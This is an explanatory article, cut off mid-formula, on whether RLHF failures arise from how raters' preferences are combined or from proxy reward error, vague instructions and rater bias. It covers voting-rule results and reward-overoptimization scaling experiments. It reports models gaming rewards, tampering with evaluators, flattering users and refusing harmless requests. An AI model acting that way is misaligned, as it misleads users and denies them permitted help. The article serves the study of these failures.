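# Whether AI alignment failures come from how preferences are combined or from faulty rewards and vague instructions

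## Four possible causes of a trained failure and how to tell them apart

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. With language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of that effort relies on human judgment. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it using people's opinions of its answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes models much more useful, but the resulting models have recurring faults. They agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy), find ways to score well without doing the task (reward hacking), and refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

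Researchers disagree about where these faults come from. RLHF combines many people's judgments into one score, much as an election combines ballots into one result. Many voting rules can pick a winner most voters did not want, and some researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, see the same problem in language models. Other researchers think that the score measures the wrong thing, that training optimizes the score too far, or that the instructions leave too much open. Which explanation a developer accepts affects what they try to fix, such as how ratings are combined or what the score measures.

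### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually has three stages. Raters, often contract workers, read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

The usual bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that a rater picks y over another response y′ is

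P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the two responses have equal scores, y gets 50% of the picks. It gets 73% if its score is 1 point higher and 88% if its score is 2 points higher. To fit the scores, developers calculate a penalty of log(1 + e^(−gap)) for each comparison. The gap is the score of the response that the rater picked minus the score of the other one. If the picked response leads by 3 points, the penalty is about 0.05, and if it trails by 3 points, the penalty is about 3.05. Developers train the reward model to minimize the total penalty. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

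A figure of 73% can describe two very different groups of raters. Everyone might find the choice close and pick y about three times in four, or 73 people in 100 might always pick y while the other 27 always pick y′. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an even split: with one comparison per person, the data cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one divided into two firmly opposed halves. Much of the dispute comes from this ambiguity, because people who assume noise treat the fit as an estimate of a shared opinion, while people who assume conflict treat it as the result of a vote.

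In the last stage developers want high scores, but they also want to keep the model close to the one they started with, because that model writes fluent and varied text. They therefore maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, the solution is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)).

Here π_base(y) is how often the starting model gives response y to the prompt, and π(y) is how often the trained model gives it. The optimization strength, β, sets how far training moves the model toward high-scoring responses. (Some papers put β on the penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimization.) Suppose the starting model gives y and y′ equally often and the score gap is 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives y 73% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 5, it gives y more than 99% of the time, so y′ almost disappears even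 though 27% of raters prefer it. Halpern and colleagues point out that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow large at this stage.

Some methods depart from the recipe by training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Others replace the raters with an AI judge, or replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a unit test that runs code to see whether it works. Failures in systems that use automatic checks are useful evidence because there are no raters to disagree.

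### Four candidate causes

An aggregation rule turns many judgments into one, and the choice of rule alone can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and none makes a mistake. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places and counts again, which elects A. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head and discards the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, which elects B. In RLHF, the rule is easy to overlook because it comes with the training loss and few developers choose it deliberately. Under idealized conditions, for example, a Bradley-Terry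 fit ranks responses by Borda count.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe proxy error as the gap between what people want from a model, which nobody can observe directly, and the reward that stands in for it. The gap may do little harm early in training, when good responses tend to score well. Strong optimization then moves the model toward unusual responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, where surface features can dominate the score. Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Wang and colleagues apply the same account to AI judges and automatic checks. For instance, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

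Instructions can also be underspecified, meaning that they leave open which behavior is wanted. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, whose raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That wording doesn't specify whether a rater should apply company policy, a personal sense of harm, or the standards of the community. Coyne suggests that such gaps may partly explain why raters in this field often agree so little. The words can also be vague. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The same problems can arise in the instructions for an AI judge or for the language model itself.

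Rater bias is a shared tendency to prefer a response for reasons that the designers would reject. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful and that raters may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Hiring more raters does not remove this bias, because a large sample averages out only independent errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the idea to raters' working conditions, which could bias the learned reward even when raters never influence each other. So far this is a hypothesis, which the paper presents as plausible and testable, and it proposes an audit.

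Calling a preference a bias requires a standard to judge it by, and Coyne shows that developers have used several. In one model, raters extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, so any consistent departure from it is an error. In another, they give evidence about something, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. In a third, they have authority as representatives of the public, like a small legislature. If raters with that authority like flattery, designers cannot simply dismiss the preference as a mistake. The definition of rater bias above uses the designers' judgment as the standard, which is much easier to accept when raters reward false statements than when they reward a political tone.

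Rater bias and proxy error overlap, since a reward model that copies biased ratings perfectly still fails to reward what the designers want. They differ in where the error enters. Rater bias distorts the raters' choices themselves. Proxy error in the narrow sense occurs when a reward model generalizes badly from sound choices, or when an automatic check covers too little of the task.

### Combining people and combining objectives

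Both sides of the dispute use the word "aggregation" loosely, mainly because of a useful mathematical result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The paper studies what happens when raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that shaped a judgment but that the reward model does not receive as input. Hidden context can include the rater's identity or the rubric the rater had to follow. In either case, the fitted reward model averages over the contexts in the manner of a Borda count.

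The real dataset in that work contains the second kind. Raters were instructed to prefer helpful and honest responses in one part of the data, and they had a different objective in the other. Training one reward model on all of the data combines the two objectives. They would conflict on a request for something dangerous even if one perfectly consistent person had done all the rating, so a fairer way of weighing people against each other would not resolve the conflict. Giving the reward model the rubric used for each comparison might help.

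Some researchers who focus on faulty rewards also use "aggregation" loosely. Wang and colleagues, who study proxy error, write that RLHF has human values "aggregated into a single, uncalibrated scalar", by which they mostly mean that one number cannot hold everything people care about. That would be true even of one person's values. Strictly, aggregation means combining the judgments of several people. Combining objectives or reward signals is a different operation, even when the algebra is the same, because its failures need different fixes.

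### The two positions

An and Du (2026) make the broadest claim for aggregation in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. They describe modern training methods as preference aggregation systems at their core, with a "hidden ballot" in the training penalty. Citing Siththaranjan and colleagues, they recast both reward hacking and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) as failures of aggregation under hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* is more careful and says that some jailbreaks can be understood this way. An and Du's wider claim depends heavily on the double meaning of "aggregation". Hidden context includes rubrics and circumstances, so a failure can fit their description even if nobody disagreed.

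Other social choice theorists make weaker or different claims. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning a reward function is a problem of preference aggregation, and tests training methods against the standards that theorists apply to voting rules. Halpern and colleagues qualify this, saying that reward modeling becomes aggregation when annotators inherently disagree. Conitzer and colleagues want social choice to guide alignment, but they look well beyond the voting rule and also ask who does the judging, by what criteria, and how expressed judgments relate to actual preferences. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) splits the task into generalizing preferences to new outputs and combining them across people, and argues that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on generalizing. Even if research has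 neglected how preferences are combined, most known failures could still have other causes.

The skeptical case has to be assembled from several works, none written to deny that aggregation matters. Ghafouri and colleagues come closest, arguing that measurement is "logically prior to preference aggregation", so researchers should ask whether responses express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. In one public dataset, the same rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In another, a rater gave a harmfulness score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

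That last number supports the skeptics less clearly than it first appears to, because removing some raters is also a decision about whose votes count. The result is equally good evidence that verdicts depend on how raters are weighted. The more consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, by about 13 points out of 100, perhaps partly because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model. The reversals by individual raters are stronger evidence for the skeptics, because no voting rule can recover a firm opinion if a rater doesn't have one.

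A second part of the case comes from Wang and colleagues, who treat verbosity, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different ways of exploiting one gap between reward and objective. A third part comes from researchers who work in social choice theory. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is supposed to track correctness directly. If such a reward favors wrong answers, they call it a "specification failure", since a correct checker would have told the answers apart. With human ratings, they trace sycophancy to what raters prefer and describe it as a feature of the preference distribution, which makes it a case of rater bias. Shapira and Procaccia also co-wrote both the Ge and the Halpern papers. The same researchers can evidently hold that RLHF is a flawed voting rule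 and that one of its best-known failures has a different origin, so the cause of each failure has to be determined separately.

### Four tests

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats whose preferences a reward model represents, how reliably we can estimate them, and how the errors spread through training as separate questions. Four tests can similarly separate the possible causes of a documented failure. In each test, we imagine a single change to the way developers trained the model and ask whether the failure would still have happened.

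The agreement test is whether the failure would still occur if all raters had the same preferences. If the model would still fail when the whole pool was replaced with copies of a single rater, whichever rater was copied, then disagreement did not cause the failure. A "yes" on this test therefore counts against the aggregation explanation. On the three tests below, a "yes" means the repair in question would have fixed the failure.

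The rule test is whether a different aggregation rule, applied to the same judgments, would have avoided the failure. If all raters prefer the bad response, switching to another standard voting rule would not help, because every such rule follows a unanimous vote. Giving raters different weights counts as a new rule, but hiring different raters does not, because it changes the judgments. OpenAI affected the judgments used for InstructGPT in this way when it screened rater applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers.

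The measurement test is whether a more accurate reward, with the same people and the same rule, would have avoided the failure. The result depends on what the reward is meant to match. A reward model that predicts the raters better will fix bad generalization but not rater bias. A reward that comes closer to what the designers want, such as a check against known facts, can fix both.

The instruction test checks whether clearer instructions to raters, judges or the model would have prevented the failure. The table lists the expected answers if each cause acted alone.

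| Cause | Still occurs if all raters agree? | Would another rule help? | Would a more accurate reward help? | Would clearer instructions help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad aggregation rule | No | Yes | No | No |
| Proxy error | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Underspecification | Yes, if everyone reads the gap the same wrong way | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| Rater bias | Yes | Only if enough raters are free of it | Only if it tracks the designers' aim | Sometimes |

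Causes rarely act alone, and a failure that needed several conditions can pass several tests. In the case of sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues find that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it. Better ratings would remove the bias, while a lower β would only limit how far it spreads. In the earlier example with β = 5, the response that 27% of raters preferred nearly disappeared partly because the rule kept only one score for each response and partly because training pushed hard on that score.

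The most awkward overlap is between the rule test and the instruction test. Suppose raters split over "helpful" because some look for information and others for comfort. The aggregation rule then decides which reading wins, so either a different rule or one more sentence in the instructions could change the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues would settle this by asking why the raters disagree. If the raters value different things, developers may need to represent several groups or personalize the model, but if they have only read a word differently, developers should fix the question. Developers often cannot tell which it is from ratings alone, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent. Finding out requires interviews with raters or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

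## What voting theory says can go wrong when preferences are combined

Most of the failures that social choice theorists predict for RLHF follow from the theorem that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. The other failures arise because real reward models cannot give every response its own score, or because a comparison shows which response a rater prefers but not by how much.

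### Why the fitted score follows Borda count

Take one prompt, and suppose developers draw pairs of responses at random from a pool and show them to random raters. Write P(y beats z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a random response z from the pool:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z).

*Distributional Preference Learning* proved the theorem for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let r be the scores that minimize the total penalty. Nudging r(y) up or down cannot reduce the penalty any further, so its derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. That derivative is proportional to the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z), which gives

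Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the actual average win rate of y, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

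A Bradley-Terry model fitted to raters' comparisons gets every response's average win rate right, but it can get individual matchups wrong when raters hold different values. The core of this result goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. If all raters share one set of values and differ only by Bradley-Terry noise, the model gets the matchups right too.

### A majority winner that loses

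*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colors. Two voters rank the colors red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If only red and blue are on offer, blue wins 3 to 2.

When green is an option, red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 Borda points, blue gets 3 × 2 = 6, and green gets 2. Red wins, even though a majority ranks blue first and blue is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the other colors 3 to 2.

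A Bradley-Terry fit to these votes scores red about 0.31 higher than blue, which implies that 58% of voters prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. If the starting model outputs the three colors equally often, then with an optimization strength of β = 1 the trained model outputs red 51% of the time and blue 38%. With β = 20, it outputs red more than 99% of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons and a prompt asking for a favorite color. With only red and blue as options, RLHF trained the model to answer blue almost always, but adding green made it answer red almost always. The prediction therefore held in a real neural network, though only for one prompt, with simulated voters and very strong optimization.

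It is debatable whether red is the wrong answer. Two voters rank blue last, and none rank red last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over narrower majority support, which suits a product that should offend few people. Critics object that the rule favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Data cleaning can also change the voting rule. Some developers collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, a model fitted to those verdicts follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Blue wins two of these votes, red wins one and green wins none, so the same five voters now elect blue.

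### Near-duplicate responses

Every voter in the color example ranks green directly below red. Green could be a copy of the red answer with a typo in it. Green cannot win, but adding it gives red five more wins and blue only three, which reverses the result. Language models often produce such near-copies, because when asked for many responses to one prompt, they tend to write the same few answers in different words.

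When options are ranked by average win rate, adding a copy of one option can change which comes first, even if raters like the copy exactly as much as the original. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. The average win rates are 60% for A, 57.5% for B and 32.5% for C, so A comes first. If a reworded copy of C is added, A still averages 60%. But two of B's three comparisons are now against versions of C, so B's average rises to about 63% and it takes first place, although no rater's preferences have changed.

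Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), prove that standard reward fitting has this weakness and propose a weighted fit that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard fit much more than the weighted one. In the A, B, C example, A returns to first place when the two versions of C share one weight.

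The repair requires someone to decide which responses count as similar, and its proof assumes that raters are almost indifferent between very similar responses. If every rater notices the typo, weighting may not help. For example, if red and green share half the weight, blue gets the other half, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie, red still has a higher average win rate than blue, 57.5% to 55%.

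### What a comparison leaves out

*Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would rather see something else. Say the information is worth 10 to each low-income user and −1 to each high-income user. Showing it would benefit users by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but they would vote against it by four to one.

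After training with β = 5, a model that initially gave both responses equally often would show the grant information about one time in a thousand. No standard voting rule would change this, since they all follow the majority when there are two options. The developers would have to ask users how much they care, or give the reward model each user's income so that it could score the same response differently for different people.

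The same work proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. It also shows that the two rankings match if, roughly, people's valuations vary around the average in the same way for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because users differ about it far more than about ordinary content. The paper also notes that giving intense preferences more weight can be dangerous, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

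Real raters are less decisive than the voters in these examples, and their noise carries information. They pick almost at random when they barely care, and more reliably the more they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much a training method can achieve with this information. In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and picks y over y′ with probability σ(s · (u(y) − u(y′))), where u is the user's valuation and s is the rater's sharpness, meaning how reliably choices follow valuations. (The paper uses β for sharpness, which is unrelated to optimization strength.) A method's distortion is the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average value that the best policy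 would give them.

The Pell Grant example fits this model after rescaling. Let the grant information be worth 1 to the 20% of users with low incomes and 0 to the others. Let the alternative be worth 0.1 to the high-income users and 0 to the low-income ones. The average values are 0.20 and 0.08. The share of picks that the grant information gets depends on how sharp the raters are:

| Rater sharpness s | Share who pick the grant information |
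|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 30% |

With s = 5, the comparisons look like coin flips, although one response is worth 2.5 times as much as the other. If developers hide the grant information among many alternatives of the other kind, every pair looks like a coin flip and no voting rule can find the best response. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove a limit on what any rule can do. If each user gives one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

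(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.53 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. Even the best rule therefore loses a lot in the worst case when raters are sharp, because the comparisons do not contain the information it would need. Collecting more information from each rater could help. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which two comparisons per rater, instead of one, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population under certain assumptions.

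RLHF does worse than this limit. Without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, its worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is twice the best possible. If training restricts how far the model may move, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially in s.

The exponential case needs an unusual setup. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response c that most raters value highly but the starting model almost never writes, so the choice in practice is between two other responses, a and b. Most raters value a at 0.1 and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Both responses lose to c almost every time, so the few raters who value b can outweigh the majority's mild preference for a. With s = 10, one such rater in 5,000 is enough to give b the higher score, although a is worth about 500 times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether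 RLHF can fail this badly when the compared responses come from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice.

### What Nash learning would change

A reward model scores all responses on one scale, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose Ana ranks the colors red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, and no single set of scores can match all three. In the Gemma experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the model trained with RLHF ended up answering green every time, which the researchers attributed to chance in training.

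Maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s, assigns each option a probability instead of choosing one winner. The probabilities are set so that an option drawn at random does at least as well in a majority vote as the option it faces from any other lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the three-way cycle, each color gets a third. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, without fitting a score, and then train the language model to win such comparisons against versions of itself.

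Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approach approximates a maximal lottery. In their experiments, a training method of this family chose blue whether or not green was an option, and chose each color about a third of the time when preferences formed a cycle. The approach's distortion also equals the lower limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for any rule, even when the model must stay close to its starting point. Exact copies of an option do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can, however close they are.

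Nash learning does not help a minority whose preferred response loses every majority vote. If 51% of raters prefer one response to all others, the maximal lottery gives that response all the probability. High-income users would still outvote the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. The optimal distortion bound allows this because it covers the average over everyone.

If half of users value only one response and the other half value only another, any policy that ignores groups gives users an average utility of 0.5 out of 1, while a policy that takes each user's group into account can give everyone 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore let the model give different answers to different groups. Their method learns from one comparison per user and protects many overlapping groups at once, such as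 age groups and regions.

They tested the group-based method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on comparisons simulated from the ratings and used held-out ratings to measure how well each group did. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with the group-based method. Both figures are small compared with the theoretical worst cases, but a test on four coffees is weak evidence about contested questions. The method also works only if developers know the relevant groups in advance and can tell which ones a user belongs to.

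### When a unanimous preference loses

If everyone prefers one response to another, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit scores the preferred response higher, in line with the standard voting rules. Real reward models are restricted, however, because the same parameters have to score all responses. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which score each response with a weighted sum of its features, and proved that fitting such a model by minimizing a standard penalty can reverse a unanimous preference.

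Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with a one-voter example. In a version with concrete numbers, responses have two features, detail and accuracy, and the voter cares twice as much about accuracy. Response b scores zero on both. Response a has 1 unit more detail than b. Response c has 0.01 less detail than b but is 0.01 more accurate, so the voter prefers c to b. If the total size of the weights is limited, the fit puts almost all its weight on detail, because nearly all of the penalty comes from the two comparisons with a, where the difference in detail is large. It then ranks b above c, even though the only voter prefers c.

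Without the limit, the fit could match this voter's preferences by making all the weights larger, but disagreement among raters can prevent this. When raters are split on a pair, a large score gap in either direction adds a large penalty for the ratings that went the other way. This keeps the weights small, so a unanimous preference about a small or rare difference can be overridden.

This makes the failure hard to classify as a fault of aggregation or of model capacity. It requires limited capacity, since it disappears when each response can have its own score, and it can occur with a single rater, without any disagreement. But Ge and colleagues designed a different rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimous preferences with the same linear model. Limited capacity seems the better description of the cause, though changing the aggregation rule is one way to fix it.

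A larger reward model would not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, if their parameters are bounded. Each proof uses a dataset built to make a model of that size fail, so it does not show that the failure is common.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) offers a way to measure the two causes separately. It splits a reward model's excess penalty, compared with a perfect predictor of people's choices, into a part from responses the model cannot tell apart and a part from preferences that no single score can fit. In the paper's example, two-thirds of raters prefer the first response to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. A model given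 only one feature cannot tell the first and third responses apart. A model given both features can tell all three apart but still cannot fit the cycle. The excess penalty is the same for both models, but it comes entirely from limited capacity in the first and entirely from aggregation in the second. More capable reward models may therefore turn some apparent capacity faults into visible disagreements.

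Better data can also help, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and spread evenly across every direction. An even spread is not enough on its own. Developers could rescale the differences to equal size, but they might need new ratings to get an even spread. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only unanimous preferences, and the model can still go against a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should always follow the majority, since the reward would then swing from one group's view to the other's as support passed 50%.

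### What these failures would look like in a deployed model

These results don't show how often the failures occur with real ratings, or whether raters misreport their preferences to exploit the rule. But each result predicts something developers could look for.

| Result | Symptom in the trained model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count overrides a majority | It favors a compromise answer that loses a direct vote among the same raters | Hold head-to-head votes on its most common answers |
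| Near-duplicates change the winner | Its preferred answer depends on how many versions of each answer were in the data | Merge the duplicates and train again |
| Comparisons omit intensity | It drops content that matters greatly to a small group and slightly annoys everyone else | Ask users how much each answer is worth to them, and compare groups |
| A single score cannot hold a cycle | It always gives one of several answers that are tied in popularity, and a new training run may pick another | Repeat the training with different random seeds |
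| A restricted model reverses a unanimous preference | It gets rare or subtle differences wrong although no rater disagrees about them | Test the reward model on pairs with unanimous ratings |

Bland or repetitive answers on their own are weak evidence for any of these, since strong optimization can also suppress responses that many raters like. Developers can tell the causes apart by looking at the reward model's scores before the language model is trained on them. In the color example, red already scores higher than blue at that stage, and lowering β would make the trained model's answers more varied without changing that order.

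## Overoptimization with a single simulated judge

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because people have to keep rating a model's responses as training changes them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's. They then optimized a language model's responses for high proxy scores and used the gold scores to check whether the responses were improving.

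### The experiment

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the researchers kept 10% of the pairs to test the proxies. The language model had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in others.

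The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. The second was reinforcement learning, which updates the model, as in ordinary RLHF. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

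The researchers compared amounts of optimization using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the optimized model's responses. If every response it gives has become twice as likely, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. A higher optimization strength β produces a higher KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 10 samples give 1.4, 1,000 give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10.0.

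The paper includes the winning answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as judged by a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Responses sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
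| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples are enough to find the right answer, but a longer search replaces it with the answer "tornado". The gold model also scores "pothole" higher than "sponge", so its scores are correct only because the experiment defines them that way. Results for a single question jump around like this, but averages over many prompts change smoothly. As the search gets longer, the average proxy score keeps rising, while the average gold score rises and then falls.

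### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

Roughly, a describes the early gain and b describes the later loss. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, predicted the results well when the experiment was then run up to n = 60,000.

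The values of a and b depend on the proxy, but made-up values can illustrate the peak. For best-of-n, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and the gold score there is a²/(4b) = 1. With 60,000 samples, 400 times as many, d is 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.66, about a third below its peak.

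For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b·d. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.15, d is about 5.3, the KL divergence is 28 and the gold score is 0.79. In the experiments, reinforcement learning did use much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in improving the gold score and in lowering it. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

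Larger proxies have a smaller b, so the gold score peaks later and higher. In the best-of-n example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from about 150 samples to about 1,400 and raises its height from 1 to 1.25. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on proxy size. Lowering b from 0.15 to 0.12 in the reinforcement learning example raises the KL divergence at the peak from 28 to 106 and the gold score there from 0.79 to 1.24.

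More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though a and b changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. The larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

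Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average 1 point above on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to systematic errors on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as giving longer answers higher scores even beyond the length where that is justified.

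### What a single judge can establish

The experiment directly applies the agreement test. The failure occurs with only one judge, so disagreement between judges did not cause it. A different voting rule would not have helped either, because with one voter every standard rule returns that voter's ranking. The judge also never compared most of the responses that cause the failure, so there are no votes on them to count differently. Using a larger proxy or more comparisons reduces the loss, as the measurement test predicts for proxy error.

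A social choice theorist can fairly reply that the design removed disagreement from the start. The experiment shows that proxy error is enough to cause overoptimization, but it can't show how many failures of deployed models have this cause, or whether disagreement would make them worse. It also can't reveal any fault in how OpenAI combined its raters' judgments when it trained the gold model. If that step overrode a minority, the experiment treats the result as part of the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not study errors in the labels themselves, such as raters choosing responses that only appear to be what they want.

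Some later experiments add noise to the labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped 25% of them at random, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. Random flips imitate careless raters, but they don't represent a group, say 25% of raters, that consistently prefers another kind of answer and that a developer could serve differently. These experiments therefore address only part of the theorist's reply.

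### Later scaling results

The experiment is now four years old, and its models are tiny by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports the rise and fall for three methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing law for the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In an idealized model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, they proved that the gain over the starting model is at most

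σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

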